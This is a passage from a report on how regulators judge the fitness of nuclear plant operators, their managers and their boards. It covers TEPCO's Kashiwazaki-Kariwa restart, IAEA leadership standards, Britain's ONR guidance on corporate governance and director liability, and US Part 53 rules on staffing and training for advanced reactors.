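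By September TEPCO reported that the plant was restoring every failed detector within a day. The company also replaced old equipment, added biometric checks and, in December, brought in a committee of outside security experts (TEPCO, 2021). Extra money and attention can fix failed detectors without changing people's habits, so the NRA took much longer to decide whether those habits had changed.

It also reopened the 2017 judgment. NRA staff looked at the findings of routine inspections and the extra security inspections, and at how far TEPCO had kept the promises in its safety programme. Between August and November 2023 they questioned the company in public and inspected records at the plant and at headquarters. For the first time, the NRA compared the promises with several years of conduct. TEPCO also revised its safety programme to make the president responsible for watching for signs of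 decline among employees and contractors.

On 27 December 2023 the NRA lifted the ban after about two years and eight months and confirmed its earlier finding on fitness. It again applied its 2017 standard, that there was no reason to find TEPCO incapable.

Local consent took almost two more years. Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, backed the restart in November 2025, although a survey had found residents split (Qazinform's *Japan restarts 1st reactor at world's largest nuclear plant since Fukushima*).

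TEPCO restarted unit 6 on 21 January 2026, a day late, because a setting error had kept a control-rod alarm from sounding in a test the previous Saturday, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Soon after the restart, another alarm went off while operators were withdrawing control rods, and they shut the reactor down until 9 February. In March a broken part in the generator's earthing system interrupted the trial again. Commercial operation began on 16 April, seven weeks behind schedule, according to Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. TEPCO accepted the delays rather than dismissing the alarms, as a reformed company would, but few companies would have done otherwise under national scrutiny.

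The reactor was running in June, when *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported that its spent fuel pool was already 88 per cent full. TEPCO plans to keep it running until an inspection in April 2027. This run is the company's first chance since 2012 to show how it behaves when each day a reactor is stopped costs it money.

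## International standards for leaders and staff, 1991 to 2022

In 2017 Japan's regulator had no established test for deciding whether TEPCO was fit to run a reactor, so it wrote its own principles. The IAEA had published requirements for the senior managers of nuclear companies a year earlier, but they set no minimum standard below which a regulator should refuse a company a licence.

### From safety culture to senior managers

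In April 1986 operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine disabled safety systems for a test, and the reactor exploded. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, reviewed the accident that year and used the term "safety culture" for what had been missing. It put most of the blame on the operators. In a 1992 revision, it gave more weight to the reactor's design and found the same poor safety culture among Soviet designers and regulators.

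*Safety Culture*, published by INSAG in 1991 and usually known as INSAG-4, defines a safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that make an organisation and its people give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. It describes what this requires of policy makers, managers and individual workers. Managers, for example, have to make responsibilities clear, see that staff are qualified, and reward people for good safety work as well as for output.

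That definition is hard for an inspector to apply, so INSAG-4 ends with lists of questions. Some are for headquarters, including whether the corporate board has expertise in nuclear plant safety and whether safety is on the agenda at its meetings. INSAG-4 was only advice, and the IAEA never turned the question about the board's expertise into a requirement.

The IAEA's management requirements at that time dealt with quality assurance, which mostly meant written procedures and checks that staff followed them. TEPCO's auditors were still working this way before 2011. In 2006 the IAEA replaced its quality assurance code with *The Management System for Facilities and Activities* (GS-R-3). It required companies to manage safety, security, quality and costs in a single system, so that a manager who saved money on maintenance would also have to consider the effect on safety. It made senior management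 ultimately responsible for the system.

The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2, 2016) replaced GS-R-3 and added requirements on leadership. The IAEA's deputy director general, Juan Carlos Lentijo, said the update showed that chief executives, as well as control-room staff, were responsible for putting safety first (World Nuclear News, *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety*).

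### What GSR Part 2 requires, and how to check it

Many of the 14 requirements in GSR Part 2 apply to "senior management", which the IAEA defines as the person or group that directs, controls and assesses an organisation at the highest level. This definition can include a board of directors, but a company could read it to mean only the chief executive's team.

GSR Part 2 has no checklist for inspectors, so the last column of this table suggests what they could reasonably ask to see for the four requirements that most directly concern leaders.

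| Requirement | What it demands | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (leadership) | Managers show leadership for safety and commitment to it | Decisions in which safety and output conflicted, and what happened to staff who reported problems |
| 3 (management system) | Senior managers establish, apply, sustain and improve the system | Minutes of their reviews, the actions they agreed, and the dates on which staff finished them |
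| 9 (competence and resources) | Senior managers determine what competences and resources safe work needs, and provide them | Refused budget requests, long vacancies, and the reasons for contracting out expertise |
| 14 (assessing leaders) | Senior managers regularly commission assessments of leadership and safety culture | Who did the assessment, whether it covered the top executives, and what changed afterwards |

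Requirement 9 is the most useful to an inspector. Senior managers have to decide which competences the company must keep in-house and which it can buy. They must keep enough technical expertise to understand the plant, and people competent to lead at every level of management. A company that buys a product or service must still be able to specify it and judge the result, which is the British idea of an "intelligent customer".

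When TEPCO cut spending on security equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for instance, an inspector applying Requirement 9 could have asked, even without expertise in intrusion detectors, who had decided that the smaller sum was enough and on what evidence.

Leadership is harder to check, because a company can produce plenty of evidence that its leaders talk about safety, as TEPCO did in its 2017 self-assessment. Better evidence is a decision that cost the company money, such as extending an outage for a repair that no rule yet required. Even then, an inspector sees only recorded decisions, and Muto's 2008 decision to refer the tsunami estimate to the civil engineering society would have looked prudent in the minutes.

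### What the 2022 guides recommend for plant managers

The IAEA supplements its requirements with guides, which set out what a company "should" do rather than what it "shall" do. In 2022 it issued new guides on the operating organisation (SSG-72) and on staff (SSG-75). The staff guide, *Recruitment, Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants*, is the closest international equivalent to the American standard for plant staff.

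The IAEA's guide SSG-75 recommends that plant managers have worked in several key areas, such as operations, maintenance and technical support. Gaining this experience usually takes 10 to 15 years and should never take less than five. Plant managers should also have management experience, which the 1971 American standard did not separately require. The head of operations should have spent at least six months at the plant or a similar one, but the guide sets no such minimum for the plant manager.

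The recommendations on education are less clear. One paragraph says plant managers should have a background in engineering, reactor physics or nuclear technology. Another accepts a university degree in management or, if national rules allow it, experience and training instead of a degree. A candidate with only a business degree would therefore meet the second recommendation but not the first. The guide also reports that managers are usually graduates in engineering or physical sciences, but its source is an IAEA survey from 1999.

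The former submarine officer who narrowly qualified on years of experience under the American standard would also pass the IAEA's five-year minimum, but her employer would have to show that her duties at sea had covered more than operations. The IAEA tells companies to weigh the number of years less than the quality of the experience, the competence of the organisation where the candidate gained it, and the candidate's level of responsibility. That is sensible, but like the American rules on equivalent experience, it leaves almost everything to the company's judgement.

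Companies should choose managers partly for their attitude to safety and their record of cautious decisions. A group of knowledgeable staff should recommend the candidate, which makes it harder for one executive to promote a favourite. Once appointed, managers should study the plant's emergency procedures and learn how to find the root causes of mishaps. Those responsible for operations should train on a simulator every year.

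SSG-75 also says the company should authorise its plant manager in writing, after assessing the manager against approved criteria. Companies typically review these authorisations every two or three years and can withdraw them. As in Britain, the company does the assessing rather than the regulator. But someone at headquarters has to sign a statement that the manager is competent and renew it later, which gives that person a reason to look at more than the plant's output.

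The IAEA's SSG-72 makes the plant manager responsible for the safe and reliable daily running of the site and for the qualifications of those who operate it. It also recommends that managers walk around the plant regularly, which might have exposed the broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa sooner.

### What changed from the older guides

The IAEA has written about plant staff for much longer than about leaders. Its *Staffing of nuclear power plants and the recruitment, training and authorization* (1979) covered the education, experience, training and authorisation of operating staff. The 2022 editions replaced two guides from 2002, *Recruitment, Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* and *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, which covered much the same subjects.

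The new editions build on requirements that the IAEA wrote or revised after Fukushima, including GSR Part 2. SSG-75 recommends that managers practise predicting when the key events of a severe accident will happen. Managers at Fukushima Daiichi had such a prediction but did not act on it. The guide also recommends that emergency exercises cover long accidents that affect several reactors at once.

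SSG-72 includes advice that clearly comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies should keep a minimum number of qualified staff on site during an epidemic, provide them with food and beds, and put the plant into a stable condition if they expect to have too few qualified staff.

### Corporate managers and directors

SSG-75 covers plant personnel and sets no education, experience or training standards for anyone at headquarters. It uses the word "directors" once, to mean the heads of technical support and engineering. Muto, Takekuro and Katsumata held none of the posts it covers when they learned of the tsunami estimate.

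In SSG-72, the IAEA says that senior managers should fund programmes that develop leadership and technical skills, and that they are accountable for whether contractors meet safety requirements. They should also support an independent oversight function that reports directly to them, and periodically evaluate whether it works. The company should have a safety committee at the plant and, where applicable, at corporate level, with outside members who have long experience of running nuclear plants.

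Oversight staff who report to senior managers may have to tell those managers that one of their decisions was a mistake. The oversight office that TEPCO set up in 2013 reported to the board instead, which is safer if the directors understand what the office tells them. SSG-72's chapters on organisation and leadership don't mention boards, so they don't cover how directors would gain that understanding.

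The IAEA has since been revising its requirements for operating plants. The draft of *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* that it sent to member states for comment adds "governance" to the title of the requirement on how a company organises itself. The IAEA (2025) has also drafted a guide on how to meet GSR Part 2. Certifico's *Informazione tecnica HSE* (2026), an Italian technical newsletter, listed the guide as published in May 2026. Until then, companies had to interpret the 2016 requirements using guides written for the standard they replaced.

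### How a standard becomes law

The IAEA's statute makes its standards binding on the agency's own operations, and on countries only for projects the agency assists. Otherwise, countries can copy a standard into law, adapt it or ignore it, so the "shall" in GSR Part 2 does not by itself bind any utility. Each country also decides how far new standards apply to plants built under older ones.

Treaties bind countries more firmly but are less specific. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member state to make sure that every nuclear installation has enough staff with suitable education and training throughout its life, but it does not specify what a plant manager has to know.

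In Western Europe, regulators have provided a route for IAEA standards into national law through the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, which they founded in 1999. The association compared its members' rules and drew up common "reference levels" for existing reactors, based largely on IAEA standards. Members committed to bringing their national rules up to these levels. The association revised the levels after Fukushima and again in 2020, when it rewrote the part on management to follow GSR Part 2.

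For example, the IAEA says that control-room operators should practise on a simulator every year, and the reference levels set a minimum of five days a year. A national regulator can put that minimum into its own rules or, as ONR does in Britain, use the levels when it writes guidance for inspectors. An inspector can then ask a plant for its attendance records.

The method works less well for leadership, because the regulators could not express "commitment to safety" as a number of days. They also set no qualification for directors. The association can't penalise members that are slow to change their rules, but members publish their progress, which puts some pressure on the slower ones.

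### Missions and peer reviews

A country can invite the IAEA to check a nuclear plant against IAEA standards. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) cover the main service for this, the Operational Safety Review Team, which began in 1982 and is open to every member state with a plant in commissioning or operation. A team of experienced staff from several countries spends two or three weeks at the plant, watching work and interviewing people. They make recommendations and suggestions, and record good practices that other plants could copy. Some of the team normally return about a year and a half later to see what the plant has done in response.

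In 2013 the IAEA sent its first mission devoted to a utility's head office, at the Czech company ČEZ, and it reviewed France's EDF the following year. These missions look at how headquarters sets policy, oversees its plants and provides them with people and money. Teams can also review headquarters as part of a plant visit. The IAEA's follow-up report on one mission to the Netherlands listed "Corporate functions" among 12 areas in which reviewers judged progress. The report also said that the Dutch organisations were responsible for any use they made of it.

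WANO, the operators' own association, reviews plants more often than the IAEA does. After Fukushima, its members agreed to have their head offices reviewed as well, about every six years. INPO does much of this work in the United States. Reviewers compare the company with WANO's performance objectives, which cover corporate leadership, governance and oversight. WANO keeps its reports confidential, while the IAEA's become public unless the country objects.

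Neither the IAEA nor WANO can shut a reactor, fine a company, remove an executive or require a director to learn anything. The IAEA's review teams come only by invitation, so the company that most needs a review can avoid one unless its government insists. WANO can put pressure on a chief executive, and its other members have reasons to support it, but it doesn't issue licences.

A national regulator can make a mission's recommendation binding by ordering the company to carry it out, or by refusing permission for a restart until it has done so. This makes a review more effective, but staff may tell the reviewers less if they expect their answers to end up in a regulator's order.

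WANO reviewed TEPCO's head office two months after Muto put off the tsunami work, and TEPCO was free to answer WANO's criticism with slogans. A regulator with the same finding could have demanded that TEPCO show which decisions had changed.

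## Britain: what the regulator expects of a licensee's board, 2014 to 2026

A company can read the IAEA's requirements for "senior management" as stopping at its chief executive. British regulators have been more explicit about directors. ONR, which became a statutory body in 2014, judges licensees against its *Safety Assessment Principles*, whose current edition dates from the same year. These are benchmarks for inspectors rather than law. Four of them concern leadership and management, and the first names directors:

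- MS.1 (leadership): directors, managers and other leaders should focus the organisation on high standards of safety. They should aim for a "high reliability organisation", one that does hazardous work for years with hardly any serious failures.
- MS.2 (capable organisation): the organisation should have the capability to keep its work safe.
- MS.3 (decision making): decisions that affect safety should be rational, objective, transparent and prudent, whoever makes them.
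- MS.4 (learning): the organisation should learn from events at its own sites and elsewhere.

Of the four, MS.3 is the easiest to apply to a particular decision. Sakae Muto's 2008 decision to seek a second opinion on TEPCO's tsunami estimate, for example, was arguably rational but neither transparent nor prudent.

Inspectors needed more than the four principles to examine a board, so in February 2023 ONR issued a guide for them, NS-TAST-GD-104. *Corporate Governance for Safety* (Stenhoff, 2023) reports that accidents abroad and incidents at British sites had shown that "experienced and otherwise competent directors can be diverted by other matters" from the worst hazards of the business. ONR therefore wants evidence that a licensee's directors know enough to understand its safety risks and spend enough time on them.

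### How inspectors examine a board

ONR based the guide on the Wates Principles, a voluntary governance code for large private companies that the Financial Reporting Council, another British regulator, published in 2018. Most licensees are large private companies. For each of the code's six principles, ONR wrote questions about safety and listed the licence conditions they relate to. Most of the questions relate to condition 17, which requires a management system that gives safety due priority.

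| Principle | What inspectors might ask | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and leadership | Do people in the company act on the values the board has written down, or do their decisions favour output? | 17 |
| Board composition | How does the choice of directors ensure that the board understands safety? How do directors keep their knowledge up to date? | 10, 12 |
| Director responsibilities | How does the board make sure that the safety information it receives is reliable? | 12, 13, 17 |
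| Opportunity and risk | How prominent is a catastrophic accident on the company's list of main risks? | 17 |
| Remuneration | Could bonus targets lead staff to report fewer mishaps than occur? | 17 |
| Stakeholder relationships | Can staff discuss safety with the board, and does the board take account of what they tell it? | 17 |

The questions about pay could have been useful at Davis-Besse, where bonuses for senior people rewarded production more than safety. An inspector could have seen that from the rules of the bonus scheme without knowing anything about boric acid.

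Inspectors start an assessment by reading documents such as the company's accounts, its policy on raising concerns, the duties it assigns to directors, and the board's papers. They check how often safety appears on the board's agendas, then interview directors and the company's own auditors and sit in on a board meeting. ONR normally does this no more than once in five years, but it looks again when a company applies for a licence, changes owner, or replaces much of its board.

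One weakness is that the company may admit the inspector only for the safety items on the agenda. The decisions that matter most for safety may come under other items, such as the budget or the length of the next outage, where directors weigh safety against money.

Companies can also prepare well-written documents. EDF Energy's *Corporate Governance Statement* (2025) lists ensuring nuclear safety and security first among the duties of its nuclear subsidiary's board, which receives standing reports at every meeting. ONR tells inspectors to distinguish such "espoused" values from "enacted" ones, which staff can see in what managers do.

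When inspectors find that a licensee has broken the law, they can take enforcement action, but they often give advice instead, according to *Corporate Governance for Safety* (Shaw, 2024), a conference paper by another ONR inspector. Advice makes sense when directors have missed some training, but it works less well with a defensive board, such as the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, who spent two years resisting private advice about Peach Bottom.

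### Can a director be "suitably qualified"?

Stenhoff tells inspectors that it should be clear how a company's arrangements for training (condition 10) and for suitably qualified and experienced people (condition 12) apply to its board. ONR doesn't specify a degree, a course or a number of years in the industry, so each licensee has to decide what its directors need to know.

A company could treat a director's job like any other. It would list the decisions the board makes that affect safety, and work out what a director needs to know to make them. That knowledge would probably include the plant's worst accidents, the main claims in its safety case, and the assumptions those claims rest on. The company would then train new directors, assess them and record the results. A training manager may find it hard to fail the chairman, so a retired chief nuclear officer from another company would be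 in a better position to do the assessments.

The Wates Principles treat competence as something directors hold collectively. ONR follows them in asking for a balance of skills and a board that "collectively" understands the business. This is a sensible way to choose directors, because a board also needs people who understand finance and law. But it can lead most directors to stop thinking about reactors, as at TEPCO, where the board left technical matters to its one or two specialists. Condition 12 helps because it applies to each person, so a company that follows ONR's guide has to explain what even its finance director should know about safety.

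ONR also expects "active challenge", meaning that people test a proposal before the company adopts it. Companies should build this challenge into every important decision that may affect safety, including management decisions, and use it to look for ways things could go wrong. ONR warns them not to leave all of it to independent reviewers. When the evidence is uncertain, it expects demonstrably conservative decisions.

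### Advice the board can test

Directors depend on what managers tell them, so they need a way of checking it. One check is the nuclear safety committee that licence condition 13 requires every licensee to have. The committee considers safety matters that the licence or ONR requires the company to refer to it, and at least one member must be independent of the company's operations. The company can reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR why.

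A second source is independent oversight, which in Britain often comes from an "internal regulator", a team of the licensee's own staff that inspects the company's work much as ONR would. ONR asks whether such a team, or an equivalent audit function, monitors nuclear safety risks and reports to the board. TEPCO's oversight office, set up after the accident, had a similar role. An applicant for a British licence has to describe its committee and any internal regulator in the application.

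Suppose the board of the plant with the doubtful fuel tank bolts is asked to delay strengthening them for 14 months, until the next outage. The directors cannot redo the earthquake calculation. Managers tell them what the delay would save, and the design authority explains that the emergency generators could run out of fuel if the tank failed. The nuclear safety committee advises that the delay is acceptable only if the company brings in a temporary tank. The internal regulator reports that the plant has missed its last three repair deadlines. A director with no engineering training can then ask when the temporary tank will arrive and why the plant would meet this deadline.

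This depends on the advice reaching the directors. ONR accepts that a committee may advise senior managers rather than the board, so a difficult opinion could reach those managers but not the directors. Inspectors therefore ask how the board uses the committee.

### When directors are criminally liable

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, directors can be prosecuted for consent, connivance or neglect in a company's safety offence. Convicted directors can be fined and, in some cases, imprisoned, and a court can disqualify them without further investigation or evidence.

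According to Stenhoff, recent court decisions have confirmed that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by organising the company so that they never learn the facts that would oblige them to act. It would be harder to convict a director who asked good questions and received false answers. After the security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the chairman of Japan's regulator wondered whether Japanese executives habitually kept themselves uninformed in a similar way.

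The Act also makes it an offence for a company to expose the public to avoidable risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. Prosecutors could in principle prosecute a company that dangerously neglected its flood protection, even if no flood had occurred. The three former TEPCO executives faced charges only after an accident had caused deaths and injuries.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 covers deaths caused by a gross breach of a company's duty of care, if failings by senior management played a substantial part. Only the company can commit that offence, but prosecutors can charge individuals with gross negligence manslaughter, a more serious crime than neglect under the 1974 Act.

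Personal liability gives directors a reason to ask about safety that a fine on the company may not. But it could also make them wary of putting doubts in writing, since a prosecutor might use the minutes as evidence that they knew of a problem.

### From "suitably qualified" to "suitable"

ONR publishes its expectations of new licensees in a licensing guide, and the wording about directors changed between the last two editions. In the November 2021 edition, ONR listed eight things it expected of a board, including getting competent safety advice and challenging the company's safety performance. It said conditions 12 and 36 applied "up to and including the executive team and Board". It also wanted the board to have a mix of suitably qualified and experienced executive and non-executive directors, the latter being directors who don't work in the company's management. It did not want representatives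 of a parent company to dominate the board.

In the April 2026 edition, ONR requires a "suitable" board but does not define the word. ONR no longer mentions the mix of directors, the parent's representatives, or applying the two conditions to the board. In the earlier edition, it also required that a licensee be able to shut down its plant without asking its parent. It now states more briefly that the licensee must be the "controlling mind" with independent authority on its site.

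The 2026 edition still warns directors that they can be prosecuted and disqualified, and it still makes the board and leadership team responsible for safety culture, money and staff. ONR must also be told about any change of 5 per cent or more in a licensee's ownership, and about a smaller stake if it gives the new owner the right to appoint someone to the board.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce may not have prompted the change, although its review of British nuclear regulation came out in November 2025, five months before the new edition. ONR's corporate plan for 2026–27 says the review points to a "radical reset" of the regulatory system. In the licensing guide, however, ONR says that the government's response to the Taskforce's recommendations may lead to significant changes, and that ONR will revise its licensing process as they take effect.

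ONR probably just shortened the text. The new edition summarises each subject and refers readers to more detailed guides, and its paragraph on directors cites the corporate governance guide. In the 2023 issue, Stenhoff repeats almost exactly the wording about suitably qualified directors and parent companies. ONR's 2025 guide on the nuclear baseline also treats directors as covered by condition 12, which ONR has not changed.

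This matters most to new companies, because an applicant that reads only the licensing guide could conclude that any respectable board is acceptable and not learn that its directors need safety training until an inspector asks about it.

The governance guide was due for review in February 2026. The new licensing guide lists it with a 2026 date and its original number, so ONR has probably reissued it, and the 2023 wording may have changed. Issue 1.4 of ONR's *Safety leadership* guide refers to the governance guide as NS-TAST-GD-108, although Issue 1.3 used 104. The most likely explanation is an editing mistake, because Issue 1.2, published before the governance guide, also used 108.

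### Ten failures and what they prove

ONR also paid for research into whether good governance makes companies safer, which was published in August 2023, six months after the guide. Corbett, Clarke and Lekka (2023), in *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety*, first searched the academic literature and found very little on the question. They then turned to accidents, because public inquiries produce far more evidence about companies that fail than about companies that stay safe.

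They chose ten cases with good documentation:

- the explosions at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and Chevron's Pembroke refinery in 2011
- the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010
- the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011
- the collapse of the Brumadinho mining dam in Brazil in 2019
- two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner, in 2018 and 2019
- the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia
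- failures in maternity care at two groups of English hospitals, in East Kent and in Shrewsbury and Telford.

The researchers read the investigation reports, along with some company documents and books, and matched what they found to the six Wates Principles. Eight themes emerged:

- departments that did not share information
- a poor understanding of risk, or plain incompetence
- conflicts of interest
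- failure or unwillingness to learn, including outright denial
- biases in the boardroom, such as optimism and a wish to agree
- a "demand for positivity"
- toxic cultures that developed gradually
- responsibility spread so widely that nobody accepted it.

In several of the cases, directors had warnings or could have had them. In East Kent, non-executive directors did not receive important information, and the board disputed the concerns that did reach it. In Shrewsbury and Telford, the board took comfort from favourable outside reviews and failed to learn from its own investigations or from families' complaints. Boeing listed safety among its "enduring values" in its 2017 annual report, but 346 people died in the two crashes, and some of the blame afterwards fell on the pilots.

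Corbett and colleagues concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that nobody has yet shown that good governance leads to good safety. Even the first conclusion should be treated with caution, because the study had no comparison group of organisations without accidents, and the researchers thought many of those would have the same faults. If so, the faults may be dangerous but of little use for predicting which company will have the next accident. NASA also has no board of directors, so the two shuttle cases are about senior officials.

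The study offers little support for the part of ONR's guide on directors' qualifications. The investigation reports rarely discussed who sat on the board, and pay did not stand out either. The main exception was Texas City, where investigators proposed adding a non-executive director with experience of refineries and process safety. Inquiries may not have looked into what directors knew. But in most of the ten cases the clearer failure was that directors or senior managers did not want to hear bad news, and safety training alone would probably not have changed that.

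ONR could test whether good governance improves safety by comparing its assessments of boards with each licensee's later safety record. Britain has too few licensees for a firm statistical answer, but even a published comparison of the best and worst boards would be more direct evidence than a study of accidents alone.

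## US rules for new reactor designs, 2019 to 2026

During the same period, the NRC was deciding how much to require of operators at reactors that may hardly depend on them. Its older rules were written for large plants with full control rooms. Companies such as TerraPower and X-energy want to build smaller or quite different reactors, and neither company has ever run a reactor.

### Reactors that don't fit the rules

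Under Part 50, the NRC's long-standing rule for licensing reactors, a company running a single reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior. This minimum is the same for a 5-megawatt reactor as for a 1,000-megawatt one. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 21 people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave, training and sickness. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost more than $3 million a year. A 5-megawatt reactor running nonstop would earn less than $2 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. Remote communities may pay several times that price, but the crew would still cost a large share of the income.

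The safety argument for a full crew is also weaker at a small plant. A day after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off about 15 megawatts of heat, while one that produces 10 megawatts at full power gives off about 50 kilowatts. Some designers plan to let that heat escape through the vessel wall into the air, without pumps. Other designs use helium, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water, so a coolant leak in those reactors would differ from the one that operators must practise every year.

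Part 50's table of crew sizes stops at three reactors. The American company NuScale wanted to run up to 12 small reactors from a single control room, and in 2021 the NRC accepted its plan to do so with three licensed operators. Other companies could ask for exemptions too, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

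The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, enacted in January 2019, required the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The resulting rule, Part 53, is an alternative to rules written mainly for water-cooled reactors (NRC, 2026). Staff had hoped to send the final version to the commissioners by December 2024. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, and it took effect a month later. Companies can still apply under the older rules.

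When the NRC proposed Part 53, it estimated that the rule would save the industry and the agency a net $53.6 million to $68.2 million per applicant, Utility Dive reported. That estimate covers the whole licensing process, so it shows little about how much the lighter staffing rules would save.

### Operators with a general licence

Part 53 separates plants according to whether their safety depends on people acting during an accident. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" is one whose designers have shown that it would meet the safety criteria without any human action to limit the accident. If such a plant lost outside power, its control rods might drop under their own weight while heat passed from the fuel through the vessel to the air. Operators might still help, but designers could not count on that help in the safety analysis. While drafting the rule,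 NRC staff also wanted designers to show that plausible human errors would not disable these features.

At these plants, "generally licensed reactor operators" may work the controls. A regulation gives a general licence to everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators don't apply to the NRC individually. Their employer trains and examines them under an NRC-approved programme.

Operators at other Part 53 plants still need individual licences. The NRC keeps their applications, examination results and medical records as it does for Part 55 operators, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*.

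| | Existing plants (Part 55 and related rules) | Part 53 plant that relies on operators | Part 53 self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual | Individual | General, with no application to the NRC |
| Examination | Company may write the written paper; NRC examiners run the operating test | NRC decides on the licence using the results | Company examines, under an NRC-approved programme |
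| Crew size | Fixed minimum numbers | Company proposes a staffing plan | Company proposes a staffing plan |
| Engineering advice on shift | Shift technical advisor, or a senior operator with a suitable degree | People who can provide engineering expertise | People who can provide engineering expertise |
| Training rule for other staff | Nine named jobs | Three broad groups | Three broad groups |
| Test for plant managers or directors | None | None | None |

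Part 53 also allows smaller crews and remote operation (PolicyRisk, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*). One crew might eventually watch several reactors in different towns.

The general licence shifts the NRC's effort from examining operators to checking the design. That is sensible if the plant doesn't depend on its operators for safety, since slow or confused operators could then do little harm. But if the analysis behind the design is wrong, operators may have to deal with an accident, and no outsider will have tested whether they can.

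The accident at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 is a reason for caution. The unit's isolation condenser was also designed to cool the reactor without pumps, and managers wrongly believed for hours that it was working. They had too little information, but they also needed to know the system well enough to suspect otherwise.

Having employers examine their own operators is close to British practice, where ONR also tests the company's core safety capability. The NRC reviews an applicant's organisation too, but Part 53 doesn't make that review more demanding for companies that will examine their own operators.

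### Supervisors, technicians and their managers

Part 53 has its own training rule for the rest of the staff. Like the 1993 rule for existing plants, it requires training based on an analysis of each job. According to the NRC's *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* (2026), the programme must cover:

- supervisors, such as shift supervisors
- technicians, such as those in maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection
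- "other appropriate operating personnel", such as auxiliary operators, people certified to handle fuel, and those who give engineering advice to the shift.

These broad groups suit a small plant, where one technician might both repair instruments and measure radiation levels. But they also give the company more room to decide whose work needs formal training. The old list included engineering support staff, but the only engineers on the new one are those who advise the shift. An engineer at headquarters who approves a change to the cooling system might therefore not be covered.

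The company must have the programme running before it first loads fuel, early enough to have qualified people ready. For small reactors that may leave the factory with fuel already inside, the deadline is before anyone starts removing the features that prevent a chain reaction during transport.

The rule mentions the company's managers only to require that they periodically check whether the training is effective. It doesn't require the managers themselves to have any training.

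The qualifications required of a plant manager will probably still depend on what the company puts in its application. The company could cite the industry standard that existing plants use, but nobody has experience at the first plant of a new type. A manager from a water-cooled plant would know how to run an outage and deal with inspectors, but might never have worked with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. A sodium specialist from a laboratory might never have managed a shift. The NRC has no formula for weighing these two kinds of experience.

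### Training without an accreditor

Existing plants satisfy the training rules through INPO's accrediting board, but INPO designed the process for companies that already run reactors. Accreditation depends partly on how well a programme's graduates do their jobs, which a company can't show before it has a plant.

At a meeting in June 2023, INPO told the NRC that it had begun discussing accreditation with some suppliers of small reactors. Miller's account lists people from TerraPower and X-energy among the attendees. NRC staff expected the industry to set different education and experience requirements for operators of the new designs. They were also preparing guidance for unaccredited programmes, and asked to be more closely involved than usual as INPO wrote its standards. Without that involvement, INPO and the NRC could have told the same company to do different things.

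In July 2026, the NRC published for comment a draft of *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, the second revision of NUREG-1220. NRC staff use the manual to review training programmes at nuclear plants, and companies may use it to design their own. The NRC continues to accept accreditation for existing types of large water-cooled reactor, but INPO still had no accreditation programme for advanced reactors when NRC staff finished the draft in December 2025. If INPO creates one, NRC staff would have to review and approve it before companies could rely on it.

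A company without accreditation has to convince the NRC directly that its training is adequate. The manual guides reviewers through the five stages of the systematic approach to training. It includes checklists for observing classes, advice on interviews, and a method for choosing which tasks to teach based on their difficulty, importance and frequency. Shutting down a reactor from a remote control centre, for example, might be rare and easy but would rank high on importance. Reviewers can examine the whole programme or take a "vertical slice", which usually means following a few tasks through every stage.

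Small companies get some flexibility. The manual is written for plants where trainers and line workers are different people, which may not be the case at a site with a dozen employees. An applicant can propose another arrangement if it explains who will do each job, and reviewers compare those roles with the tasks found in the job analysis. If the arrangement still breaks a rule, the company needs an exemption.

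The draft applies to applications under the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, not Part 53. But NRC staff said in 2023 that their training guidance for Part 53 would draw largely on the same manual. Under either set of rules, a new company that goes straight to the NRC skips the accrediting board's hearing, which may be the only time outsiders regularly question a company's leaders about training.

### The 2025 order and what has followed

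On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months. In March 2026 NRC officials said they would meet the 23 November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). On 3 September Judi Greenwald of the pro-nuclear group Nuclear Innovation Alliance said the agency had proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August alone.

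In May 2026 the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed a new Part 57, which goes further than Part 53 for the smallest reactors. To qualify, a company would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly what an average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The NRC also asked for views on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

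The largest proposal, the NRC's 553-page *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, appeared on 1 July. It would amend Part 53, which had been in force for two months, but not Part 55.

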